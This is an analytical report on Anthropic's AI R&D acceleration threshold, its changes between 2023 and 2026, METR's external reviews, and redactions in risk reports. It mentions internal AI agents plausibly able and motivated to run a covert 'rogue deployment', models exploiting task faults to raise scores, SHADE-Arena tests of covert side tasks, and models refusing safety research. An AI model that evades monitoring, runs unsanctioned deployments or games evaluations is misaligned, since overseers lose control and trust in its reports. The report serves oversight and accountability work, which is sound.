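However, outsiders have less to check. Anthropic also keeps some of its biology results and cut-offs secret because they are sensitive, although it shares its full assessment with outside testers. Judgement is also more easily swayed by pressure. Someone who decides that a result of 2.53 is too close to the 2.8 cut-off could next time excuse a 2.9 because it is only slightly over.

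Developers could make expert opinions harder to distort by asking experts to write down, before testing begins, which findings would change their minds. They could also publish disagreements and use outside experts. An outside expert's judgement is more useful than a score nobody believes, though even with these measures it would be harder to check.

### How much of the decay comes from gating?

Fast progress explains most of the saturation. GPT-4o beat the human average in virology more than a year before OpenAI first rated a model High. The high scores also point to progress rather than gaming, since gaming a test for dangerous capabilities would produce suspiciously low scores.

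Some of the developers' choices are also the opposite of what Goodhart's law would suggest. OpenAI counted refusals as successes and counted one success in 16 attempts as a pass, both of which raise scores. Anthropic treated a result below its own cut-off as a reason for stronger safeguards. These choices are hard to reconcile with a general effort to clear models by any means.

Of the problems with these tests, hurried testing is probably the one that gating worsens most. A test that must finish before a release can delay it, which gives the company a reason to shorten the test. But competing companies would want to release models sooner even without a threshold, and frequent updates also leave less time for each test. The available evidence isn't enough to separate these causes. Cheating has a different cause, since a model may exploit faults in a software task simply to get a higher score,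 whether or not the task is tied to a safety threshold.

The favourable evidence comes only from cases where the company already had practical safeguards. When companies could not rule out a dangerous capability in Claude Opus 4, ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5.3-Codex, they released the models with more monitoring and some blocked requests instead of withholding them.

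## How Anthropic's threshold for AI-accelerated research changed from 2023 to 2026

Since October 2024, Anthropic has had a threshold for models that speed up AI research. It has since changed how it defines the threshold, what evidence it relies on and what it must do after crossing it. In November 2026, the company told prospective investors that it had met the threshold.

If AI models do much of the work of building their successors, the successors arrive sooner and can do still more of the work, which leaves less time to check whether each one is safe. According to hugobowne's *Autonomy Threat Models*, Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview applies this concern to any field where very fast progress could upset the global balance of power, such as weapons, energy or robotics.

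The protections that matter are security against theft, close monitoring of internal work and, if those fail, a slower pace. Blocking dangerous requests from the public doesn't help, because the company's own staff and systems are using the model.

### The wording in each version

| Version of the policy | What counted as crossing |
|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2023 | No formal threshold for AI research, only one for early signs of self-copying |
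| 2.0, October 2024 | Fully automating entry-level AI research, or dramatically accelerating "effective scaling" |
| 2.1, March 2025 | The same two abilities, now separate levels called AI R&D-4 and AI R&D-5 |
| 2.2, May 2025 | No stated change |
| 3.0, February 2026 | Compressing two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 pace, into one |
| 3.1, April 2026 | A clearer definition, in which "progress" means AI capabilities overall and not researchers' productivity |
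| 3.2 and 3.3, April and May 2026 | No stated change |
| 3.4, July 2026 | Replacing all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or doubling the pace of progress |

The split in March 2025 gave each level its own requirements. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.1* (2025) defined AI R&D-4 as the ability to do the whole job of a junior researcher working remotely for the company. That level required ASL-3 security and an "affirmative case", an argument that the company had found and reduced the risks from models pursuing harmful goals. AI R&D-5 was the ability to cause "dramatic acceleration in the rate of effective scaling", meaning faster growth in computing power and training methods combined. It required at least ASL-4 security, which would protect a model's weights from state-level attackers.

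After the split, crossing the lower level would have required fairly little new work from Anthropic. It had ASL-3 protections in place by May 2025, so its main new duty would have been to write the affirmative case. At the upper level, however, Karnofsky saw no way to secure the models in time without a pause or something close to one.

Version 3.0 no longer treated the entry-level researcher as a separate level. Readers then noticed that its wording about doubling the rate of progress could mean either that AI capabilities were improving twice as fast or that researchers were getting twice as much done. Anthropic specified in version 3.1 that it meant capabilities, and said the clarification didn't significantly change the policy.

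The choice made a large practical difference. In October 2026, Anthropic employees who used its most capable internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* A few months earlier, they had reported about half that gain with Claude Mythos 5. These estimates would have put Anthropic well past a threshold of doubled productivity, yet capabilities were improving only about twice as fast as before. Researchers who write code faster may still have to wait for experiments to finish, and people tend to be poor judges of how much AI helps them. The reading Anthropic chose is harder to satisfy, but it also describes the danger better.

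The current threshold appears in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) explains that a model can meet it by being able to replace Anthropic's entire research and engineering staff at competitive cost. This is much harder than replacing one entry-level researcher.

Anthropic can also meet it through the pace of progress, if four conditions hold:

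1. The company observes or expects as much progress in one year as it would see in two years at baseline.
2. The pace is that fast compared both with what Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI and with the fastest extended progress it has seen without such help.
3. It is plausible that automated research accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to causes such as more staff or more computing power.
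4. If the trend continues, even greater acceleration seems likely.

This route can reveal a dangerous speed-up long before AI replaces anyone. But the threshold then applies to the whole company rather than a single model. Testers can test a model directly, but the pace of progress has to be estimated from many models over many months, and someone has to decide what pace is normal.

### From task tests to a staff survey

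In 2025 Anthropic could still rule out both levels with its checkpoint, a set of software tasks that take two to eight hours. Once a model passed it, the company would report on its progress towards ASL-3 security and begin testing for the full thresholds. As models improved, Anthropic could no longer rule out the levels this way.

When Anthropic placed Claude Opus 4.6 below AI R&D-4 in February 2026, it wrote that this required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It did not rely on those assessments alone. When it launched Claude Opus 4.5, it had promised a sabotage risk report for every later model that was clearly more capable. In a pilot report from October 2025, which METR reviewed, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic had concluded that the risk from the company's deployed models was very low but "not fully negligible". Anthropic was therefore doing most of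 what AI R&D-4 required without declaring that a model had reached it, much as it had applied ASL-3 protections to Claude Opus 4 as a precaution.

The company's first risk report, also from February 2026, had to cover the broader danger that its models could automate research. Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff about their use of the model and concluded that the risk of catastrophe was very low.

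METR reviewed this part of the report and found that the evidence didn't support the conclusion. The sample was small, the answer options were too coarse, and the questions were poorly framed. METR's earlier research had also shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". Anthropic's argument also didn't account for the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating it completely.

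Sixteen answers can establish little about the staff as a whole. Even if all 16 people had said the model couldn't replace a researcher, and they were a random sample of the staff, as many as about 17% of their colleagues could still disagree, at the usual 95% confidence level. Leaving out the missing answer raises that to 18%, so the miscount hardly affects the statistics, though it is a careless mistake in a document meant to reassure the public. A larger sample would reduce this uncertainty, but it wouldn't help if most employees misjudge what AI contributes to their work.

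METR nonetheless agreed that the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 was very low, because it had run its own evaluations and nobody outside Anthropic had publicly reported that the model could automate research in an important field. On the report's evidence alone, METR would probably have disagreed. The lack of outside reports is reasonable evidence about a model on sale to the public, but it would be no evidence about a model that only Anthropic's staff could use. Within months, the company's most capable models were restricted to its staff.

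In response, Anthropic planned changes to the report. METR considered these changes in a second review, *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, and still found the argument inadequate. METR had recommended better surveys and evidence that would give earlier warning of faster progress. Anthropic's next report relied much more on such early-warning evidence.

### A factor of 1.97

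Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers models up to 15 July. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the clearest task tests by then no longer registered improvements, so the company looked at trends in the pace of progress. In the public version, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its work considerably, though "not yet by a factor of 2".

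The unredacted report was less definite than the public version, which didn't show how close the estimate was to 2. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2, and the company thought this was more likely to be too high than too low. But it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

METR read both versions. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, it agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. It calculated that figures in the private report implied an acceleration of 1.97. The formula is:

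acceleration = current pace of progress ÷ baseline pace

Anthropic's figure of 1.97 was 1.5% below the threshold of two. At that rate, two years of ordinary progress would take about 371 days, compared with 365 at the threshold. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two", and concluded that the public report "overall understates" the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

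METR's criticism is fair. "Less than 2" was true of the central estimate, but a reader would take it to mean that Anthropic was clearly below the threshold. The company could have published a sentence about its uncertainty without revealing how it trains models.

According to Zinner, METR reports that most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards the view that Anthropic had not crossed the threshold in July. This fits METR's other findings. If the best estimate is just below 2 and is more likely to be too high than too low, it is plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold, but somewhat more likely that it had not.

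Version 2.1 required Anthropic to show that a model was below the threshold, and to treat a close call as a crossing. An estimate of 1.97, with an admission that the true figure might exceed 2, couldn't have met that standard. Under the later policy, Anthropic could publicly describe such a case as "not yet" crossing the threshold. The comparison isn't exact, because version 2.1 defined acceleration in terms of effective scaling and might have produced a different number.

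### How the baseline decides the answer

A 1.5% shortfall is meaningful only if Anthropic knows the baseline very precisely. If the true baseline were 10% higher, the current pace would give an acceleration of 1.79. If it were 2% lower, the acceleration would be 2.01, which is above the threshold.

The policy has used more than one baseline. Version 3.0 referred to progress in 2018–2024. The current text refers to the progress Anthropic would expect without much help from AI, and to the fastest progress it has made over an extended period without that help. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a separate study of the company, compared the current pace with that of March 2024 to October 2025. The size of a speed-up may depend on which baseline is used.

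METR's main measure was AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks into a single scale. METR estimated how quickly the scores of Anthropic's models had risen since October 2025 and divided that rate by the earlier one. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the results under different assumptions. The last column of the table shows how long Anthropic would take, at each rate, to make two years of baseline progress.

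| Estimate | Acceleration | Time for two years of baseline progress |
|---|---|---|
| AECI, Anthropic's models only | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) | 12.6 months |
| AECI, including other developers' models | 1.4 | 17.1 months |
| Lowest result from other ways of analysing the data | 1.1 | 21.8 months |
| Highest result from other ways of analysing the data | 2.9 | 8.3 months |
| METR's calculation from the private August report | 1.97 | 12.2 months |
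| The threshold | 2 | 12 months |

The 1.97 figure and METR's benchmark estimate measure different things. The 1.97 covers the period to July and, according to Brinsa, came from one of Anthropic's leading indicators, which are meant to detect faster research before it shows up in finished models. Benchmark scores are available only after the company has done the research and trained the model. Still, the 95% interval around METR's estimate is more than 40 times as wide as the gap between 1.97 and the threshold of 2, and no available measurement could establish which side of the threshold Anthropic was on.

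Including other developers' models has the same effect on the estimate as raising the baseline by about 36%. METR says this may be because Anthropic's early models scored below their true ability, which would make its later progress look faster than it was. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do, in which case the comparison understates its progress. METR also warns that Anthropic's growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, and that AECI concentrates on tasks with answers that are easy to check. But some growth rates had risen further by October, and AECI has at times understated the growth in models' practical effects.

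Any ratio of this kind also assumes that a one-point gain on the index represents the same amount of progress at every level. One internal model, which Anthropic calls Model 2, makes this doubtful. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz points out that it was only 1.5 points ahead on AECI, or about a month of progress. But its lead looked much larger on the test closest to the danger in question, which measures how well models can substitute for Anthropic's researchers. Model 2 scored 62.8% on that test, compared with 50.3% for Claude Mythos 5.

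The cause of the acceleration is just as hard to establish. When scores jumped with Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic interviewed the people involved and attributed the gains it could identify to human research. In August it was fairly confident that the faster progress of 2025 had come mainly from causes other than AI, but thought AI had been a key factor in keeping up the pace since then. In October, METR's best guess was that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, and it was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause.

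Whether that estimate puts Anthropic over the threshold depends on how one reads the policy. Suppose Anthropic's pace has doubled from 1 to 2 and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, so that the pace without AI would be 1.2. The current pace is then only 1.67 times what today's researchers could do without AI (2 ÷ 1.2), which is well short of the threshold, but it is twice the earlier trend, which is enough to reach it.

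The policy's wording favours using the earlier trend as the baseline. It requires only that automation plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, a condition that would be pointless if the baseline already removed every other cause. But the policy also compares the current pace with Anthropic's fastest extended progress without much help from AI. If the human-led speed-up of late 2025 lasted long enough to count as "extended", the baseline rises and the threshold becomes harder to reach. The definition that Zinner describes doesn't specify how long "extended" is, so Anthropic decides whether the speed-up counts.

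### The filings of autumn 2026

Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, so it had to describe its risks to investors in a prospectus. In the first filing, on 26 October, it warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened. Zinner compared this passage with two later versions.

On 2 November Anthropic added that it had "in the past not identified" such an acceleration until after it had happened. It also told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. METR published its two assessments three days later. The same day Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for applying the policy, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own but that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up research. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he promised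 that the company would report in the coming weeks on the pace of progress and on where it stood in relation to its policy.

On 9 November Anthropic published the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest released model. Anthropic didn't think the model had met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain", and wrote that it didn't seem close to replacing the company's researchers. The next day, in another amendment to the prospectus, the company announced that it had met the threshold. It based this on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", not on what it had observed from current ones. It also removed a statement that it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold.

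The card concerns one model and the filing concerns the whole company, so both can be right. Claude Mythos 5.2 may not be responsible for the acceleration. Anthropic had trained three unreleased models between July and October, and METR's estimate rose when it included internal models. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz puts the change at roughly 1.7 to 1.9.

METR's findings for October also fit the policy's conditions reasonably well. It estimated that capabilities were improving about twice as fast on well-specified tasks, though it wouldn't have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times as fast. It thought AI was responsible for most of the speed-up. It had seen no sign of a bottleneck that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months, although its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times during the study. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, had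 already concluded from her colleagues' report and her own reading of the policy that Anthropic had crossed the threshold.

Basing the decision on expectations is sensible for a threshold meant to give early warning. Anthropic acknowledged in its filing that much of its evidence came from "lagging indicators". A company that waits for finished models to prove that progress has doubled will act too late. But forecasts are harder to check than results. Anthropic redacted METR's account of its forecasts for future models and, according to Zinner, didn't tell investors which models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when.

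Anthropic announced the crossing in the November filing for its share offering. Two days later, Zinner could find no mention of the new determination in the company's newsroom or on the page where it logs changes to its policy, although Anthropic had used that page in February to report that Claude Opus 4.6 was below AI R&D-4. Someone who followed Anthropic's safety publications but not its share offering would have missed the crossing.

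### What Anthropic had to do next

By November 2026, crossing the threshold no longer triggered any requirement as demanding as the security that version 2.1 had required at the upper level. The current policy relies instead on plans Anthropic introduced with version 3.0, such as security projects, internal monitoring and risk reports. Under the monitoring plan, called "eyes on everything", the company would record critical AI-development work and use AI to look for threats from staff and models. It also plans to assess its models' alignment systematically by studying their inner workings and trying to provoke bad behaviour.

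These measures are useful, and the monitoring addresses a real danger. Anthropic warned in its filing that it "may lose visibility" into parts of its own work as AI does more of it. But most of the plans have no fixed standard that an outsider could use to judge whether they succeeded. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* says the company planned to have taken the security and monitoring steps by the time it reached the threshold. On 10 November, Anthropic told investors it was still "evaluating the implications" of having met the threshold.

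Once the threshold is met, more also depends on Anthropic's promise to delay if it has a clear lead and can't show that the risk is contained. But the company itself judges whether each condition holds.

Withholding a model from the public offers little protection against the risks of AI-accelerated research, because Anthropic's staff were using the unreleased models to speed up research. By August, Anthropic had decided not to release Model 2 but wasn't slowing development broadly, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

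### Three explanations for one threshold

Developers can cite this history as evidence that they learn. Anthropic clarified an ambiguous definition after readers noticed it. It replaced a weak survey with measures of the pace of progress after METR had asked for earlier warning signs. It admitted that it had missed an earlier acceleration, then declared the threshold met based on forecasts rather than waiting for more data. Anthropic does not appear to have been determined to deny that it had crossed the line. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the changes to the policy in October as necessary for flexibility, according to Mowshowitz.

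But competition, rather than learning, explains why the consequences became weaker. Anthropic dropped the security requirement because it didn't expect to be able to meet it without falling behind competitors. It hadn't discovered that accelerated research was safer than it had thought in 2025, or that thieves were less interested in its models.

The order of events matters most to critics. Anthropic found AI R&D-4 hard to rule out on 10 February 2026, removed the binding consequences of both levels on 24 February, and declared the new threshold met on 10 November. The requirement that would have been hardest to meet therefore disappeared about eight and a half months before the company would have had to meet it. The interval was longer than the eight days before Claude Opus 4 and gave outsiders time to object, but a threshold that could once have forced a pause now led to reports and research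 projects.

Karnofsky would expect the same sequence for a more favourable reason. He argued that the company would assess risk more honestly once a worrying finding no longer threatened to stop its work. The November determination supports his argument, since it is hard to imagine Anthropic volunteering it based on forecasts if doing so had meant a pause. The August report counts against his argument, because the public version was less candid than the private one even though the consequences were already weak by then. Commercial secrecy and concern for reputation can distort a finding even when no pause is at stake. The prospectus may also explain the later candour, because a company selling shares can be sued if it conceals a serious risk from investors.

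In his review of the August report, Mowshowitz predicted that a company would find a way round its threshold if a model crossed it in a way that seemed harmless, and would treat the threshold as crossed if a model seemed dangerous but had not technically crossed it. He thought Anthropic and OpenAI had so far made good decisions this way. He would still prefer them to honour thresholds they had come to think mistaken, because a company rushing to release a model will find reasons to make exceptions. The November determination fits the second half of his prediction, since Anthropic acted before any current model had met the definition.

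The 1.97 is a single figure, so it can't establish a pattern of scores just below a cut-off, which would be one sign of a measure being gamed, as Goodhart's law describes. METR also calculated the figure itself, from data that Anthropic had given it, and Anthropic had told METR in the private report that the company might be over the threshold. Fast progress is enough to explain why the task tests stopped working.

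The measure's weakness is that it allows many defensible answers. METR's alternative analyses ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, so a company that can choose among them after seeing the results can report a figure above or below 2 without falsifying anything. Anthropic could have removed much of that freedom by specifying the index, the baseline dates and the treatment of uncertain results before seeing the results.

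## How public and internal measures differ

In August 2026 Anthropic told the public that AI had not yet doubled the pace of its research, while figures in its private report implied a factor of 1.97. Anyone who judged the company by the public version lacked this number, which was the most important one. Outsiders can lack such information because a company has stronger models than the ones they can test, tracks progress with measures that don't match its public reports, or removes evidence from what it publishes.

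### Models that only insiders use

Unreleased models create a larger gap between public and internal measures than early versions do. Outside testers sometimes receive early versions, but they usually can't test unreleased models and may not know they exist. Unreleased models also affect how fast progress appears to be. In September 2026, Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5 put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more, according to Mowshowitz. The card for Claude Haiku 5.5 put it at 1.7 times, while METR's figure was 1.9 once it included unreleased models.

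That difference is well within METR's margin of error, but the internal models also changed the shape of the trend. Mowshowitz thinks that someone who looked only at released models could have argued that progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old pace. The unreleased models rule out that argument. He also quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford, who points out that AI companies can run their models with far more computing power than customers can. Insiders may therefore get more out of the same model than outsiders do.

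METR has made the broadest attempt to examine internal models. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot in which METR investigated whether AI agents, models that carry out tasks on their own, might intentionally cause harm inside the companies that built them. Between 16 February and 16 March, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought, the written reasoning the models produce before they answer. The companies also shared information they don't publish, such as how they used the models internally.

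METR studied the agents' capabilities, their alignment and the companies' monitoring. Its main conclusion, in *Progress Report* (2026), is that internal agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", in which a group of agents runs without people knowing. This does not mean that any agents had done so, and a minimal deployment might not last long or do much damage.

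Readers received less detail than the companies did. According to Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*, a copy of METR's announcement, METR wrote a private report for each company, which could then approve the non-public evidence METR wanted to use. METR states that the redacted information was not important to its conclusions, except where the public report notes otherwise. Readers can therefore judge roughly how much they are missing, but they have to trust METR's statement.

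The pilot also covered only one month. METR published the report on 19 May, nine weeks after testing ended. The pilot took place too early to cover the three unreleased models that Anthropic trained between July and October. To keep up with internal models, outsiders would need continuous access, or a new assessment whenever a company began to use a much more capable model.

### Claude's share of the research

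In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research Claude "leads" under human supervision. The share rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. Yet in the evaluations for its system cards, Anthropic had not found a sustained doubling in the pace of progress.

Both findings can be true, because doing a quarter of the work is different from making all of it go twice as fast. Suppose that the index measured working time, that Claude did its 26% instantly, and that people did the rest at their old speed. The work would then take 74% as long as before:

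maximum speed-up = 1 ÷ (1 − 0.26) = 1.35

Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law. Claude would have to lead at least half the work to double the pace on its own. If 26% of the work took no time, people would have to do the other 74% about 1.5 times as fast to double the pace. Anthropic's staff told METR that AI was speeding up research mainly by assisting people, and the share of work that Claude leads doesn't include this help.

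The index could also overstate Claude's contribution. If researchers carried on with 74 projects as before and Claude added 26 minor ones that nobody would otherwise have attempted, Claude would lead 26% of the projects without speeding up the important work.

Anthropic disclosed that its own models made the ratings. The ratings may be wrong about who led a piece of work, perhaps because the written record shows what Claude did in more detail than what researchers decided in conversation. If the same model rated both months in the same way, a constant error couldn't explain most of the rise, so the trend is more believable than the exact share. To check the ratings, outsiders would need to see a random sample of the work and rate it themselves.

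In September 2026, OpenAI announced that, by its own measurements, it had built an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. But people still had to intervene in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that its agents completed. A reader who knew only the few-day figure would overestimate how independently the system worked.

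| Measure | What it captures | Figure |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's index | Share of its AI research that Claude leads | 26% in August 2026 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 system card | How fast Anthropic's models are improving, compared with the earlier trend | 1.7 times |
| METR's benchmark estimate | The same, including unreleased models | 1.9 times |
| Informal polls of Anthropic staff | How much more productive people think AI makes them | About 12 times |
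| OpenAI's research intern | Length of the research tasks a system can do under human direction | A few days |

Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considered the staff polls very weak evidence, partly because respondents put little effort into their answers. The other figures are more informative, but nobody can convert one into another or use them to compare Anthropic with OpenAI. A company can therefore make automated research look close or distant by choosing which measure to publicise, without misreporting anything.

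### What METR saw and readers didn't

Since 2025, METR has reviewed several safety reports with access to private versions or other confidential evidence. The table shows what METR saw in each case and what was missing from the public documents.

| Subject and date of METR's work | What METR saw | What readers didn't get |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, August 2025 | OpenAI's answers to a checklist of assumptions, and the model's reasoning | Details of the checklist, longer extracts of reasoning and background to an interim report |
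| Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, October 2025 | The full risk report, an internal critique of it and sample test data | Details of training and of differences between models, and the checklist answers |
| Claude Opus 4.6, March 2026 | The full risk report and answers to more than two dozen questions | Five passages and some of the private answers |
| Automated research, May 2026 | Some of the internal evidence behind the February risk report | The evidence itself, which Anthropic only summarised |
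| Misalignment, October 2026 | The internal version of the August risk report | Nothing from METR's review, which Anthropic left unredacted |
| Faster research, November 2026 | Scores for unreleased models, training data, internal analyses and about 15 interviews | Most of the evidence that METR found most informative |

The earlier redactions were small. Lucas Sato of METR wrote that those in the GPT-5 evaluation had no effect on its conclusions. For the 2025 report on Claude Opus 4, Anthropic chose what to remove and asked METR to comment publicly on its choices. METR approved of the redactions overall in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), after considering how much Anthropic had removed, whether its reasons were sound, whether it had balanced its own interests reasonably against the public's, and whether the missing material affected any of METR's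 disagreements with the report.

Only one group of redactions mattered to METR's assessment. It covered the increase in effective computing power used to train Claude Opus 4 compared with its predecessor, and the differences between Opus 4 and Opus 4.1. METR recommended that Anthropic summarise this material. Anthropic added that it had given METR an estimate of the increase and some details of how the models differed, but it kept the estimate secret.

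Information shared privately can leave a gap in a public report that is harder to notice than a redaction. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report*, which covers Claude Opus 4.6, METR dropped one criticism after Anthropic privately explained why the model refused to help with AI safety research less often than earlier models did. Readers know that the explanation satisfied METR, but not what it was.

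Anthropic also told METR about methodological problems in its experiments with SHADE-Arena, which tests whether a model can carry out a suspicious side task without attracting attention. Opus 4.6 had probably done worse on the test than the company reported. This made METR slightly less worried about the model but slightly more worried that other experiments in Anthropic's report contained errors. METR disclosed the problems in its review, but someone who read only the version of the report that METR had reviewed wouldn't have known about them.

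The number of redactions is a poor guide to how much a company has withheld. In its May 2026 *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR found no specific redactions to comment on in Anthropic's February report. But the report relied heavily on internal research tests, monitoring and a staff survey, and Anthropic published only summaries of the results, so the underlying evidence was not there to redact. METR did not review whether leaving out that evidence was appropriate.

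In November 2026 METR saw the most material but could publish the smallest share of it. Mowshowitz notes that METR sent Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages, and that the company removed most of the evidence that had influenced METR's conclusions. The cuts included METR's analysis of possible bottlenecks to further progress. Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't already public. In return, METR could say that Anthropic had used this right and whether METR's findings depended on the missing material, and it could freely publish its broadest conclusions about risk. METR described the kinds of evidence it had left out where it could, though some were hard to describe without revealing confidential information.

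METR needed deeper access than before to study research inside the company, and this access exposed it to more sensitive material. Its assessment was therefore better informed but harder for the public to check.

### A change log without its earlier versions

Anthropic publishes its Frontier Compliance Framework to meet its legal duties. According to Zhu, the framework's change log describes four versions between December 2025 and July 2026, but Anthropic has withdrawn the first three from the website that hosted them. Readers can see what Anthropic says it changed, but they can't compare the texts or calculate a silent revision rate.

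Anthropic provides a marked-up copy of every revision to its voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy since version 2.2, so the promises it can drop at any time are easier to track than the ones the law holds it to. This difference may be an oversight or routine legal practice. California's law requires a company to publish a materially modified framework within 30 days, with a justification, but doesn't require a full list of changes. As Zhu points out, a justification explains why a company changed the document, but readers also need to know everything that changed.

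Secrecy is a weak reason for withdrawing these texts, because Anthropic had already made them available. It could restore them at almost no cost.

### What secrecy protects

Publishing some of the missing evidence could do harm. Detailed results from tests on biological weapons might help an attacker, and a full description of a company's monitoring might help someone evade it. Anthropic attributed one of the five redactions in the Claude Opus 4.6 report to public safety and the other four to "intellectual property protection". METR thought that publishing the five passages would have had downsides for Anthropic without much improving the public's understanding of the risk, although the company could have released part of one passage with little downside.

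Anthropic also argues that keeping commercial secrets can serve safety. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote in November 2026 that explaining exactly what was speeding up research would give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster, which would increase the risks that worried METR. According to ETV Bharat, he accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check and said the company was still weighing the pros and cons.

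This is a good argument for withholding research methods but a weaker one for withholding results, because a rival can't copy a technique from an estimate of how much it helped. Anthropic also gains commercially from the same secrecy. Outsiders can't tell which motive led to a particular redaction unless someone who has seen the passage can comment on it, as METR did in its earlier reviews.

The harm from secrecy depends partly on how clear the hidden evidence is. If any competent reader would reach the same conclusion, one trusted reviewer may be enough. But METR reports that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were uncertain what it meant. Other experts would have been especially useful here, but they couldn't see the evidence.

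In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues more broadly against private judgement. Companies rarely make standard safety claims that an auditor could confirm or refute, and nobody has a settled method for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. When a model does well on an alignment benchmark, it is hard to know whether its training simply taught it to do well on that benchmark. Cotra, writing in a personal capacity and not for METR, therefore thinks talk of "auditing" is premature. Researchers first need to develop standards, which they can't do if they have to rely on opaque judgement.

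### Access by invitation

Donors fund METR, and its *Featured Research* says that METR accepts no compensation for assessing risks. This removes an obvious conflict of interest, but METR still depends on the companies. Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have given it access to models and free tokens, the units of text that developers normally charge for. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* notes that METR uses these for its research and engineering as well as for evaluations. A company that disliked METR's findings could hurt it by refusing further access.

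Companies have also had power over what METR writes. OpenAI's staff had to approve METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) state in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic could have vetoed their review or redacted any part of it. Anthropic did neither. METR made minor changes in response to the company's feedback but kept its conclusions the same. An unused veto can still influence a reviewer who wants the work published, and readers would have no way of noticing.

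METR doesn't seem to have softened its criticism much. It said publicly that Anthropic's February report failed to support its conclusion, and later that the August report understated how much research had sped up. But neither finding stopped a release, so this record doesn't show how a company would respond to a review that threatened one.

Reviewers also influence the documents they assess. An earlier version of METR's 2025 review listed 6 significant issues and 17 minor ones, while the published version listed 3 and 9, partly because Anthropic had fixed some of the problems. The fixes improved the risk report but also made the company's original reasoning look better than it was. METR handled this more openly for Claude Opus 4.6. It published reviews of both versions of the report it had received and recommended that readers consult the first review because it covered Anthropic's original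 submission.

Companies can also influence a review by deciding what the evaluators see. Mowshowitz reports that during the 11-week investigation in autumn 2026, Anthropic withheld a small amount of information as too sensitive, and that the interviews excluded some topics. Two Anthropic researchers worked closely with METR, collecting and analyzing data and commenting on the results. METR needed their expertise, but it depended on the company to point out what was important. After its 2025 review, METR acknowledged that its practices would not withstand a developer that tried to game the process.

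### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026 Amodei proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies. Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had done this, giving six METR employees company computers, office space and access to roughly the same internal tools as its own risk assessment teams. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that METR may publish its assessments without prior approval, but Anthropic can remove limited kinds of information, including customer data, legally privileged material and some details of model architecture.

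UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*, which relays reporting by TechCrunch, describes three levels of outside evaluator. At the lowest level, organisations such as SecureBio carry out narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish. Evaluators at the middle level receive more information and can publish without permission. METR was the only organisation at the top level, and can also say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. Anthropic compares the arrangement to the permanent inspectors whom regulators place in large banks.

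Bank inspectors, however, work for the state, and a bank can't ask them to leave. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs argues that the comparison is also weak because large banks have whole teams of inspectors and decades of established procedure. Six people at an AI company, he says, would spend most of their time just keeping up with its internal documents. He welcomes the arrangement but considers it a pilot.

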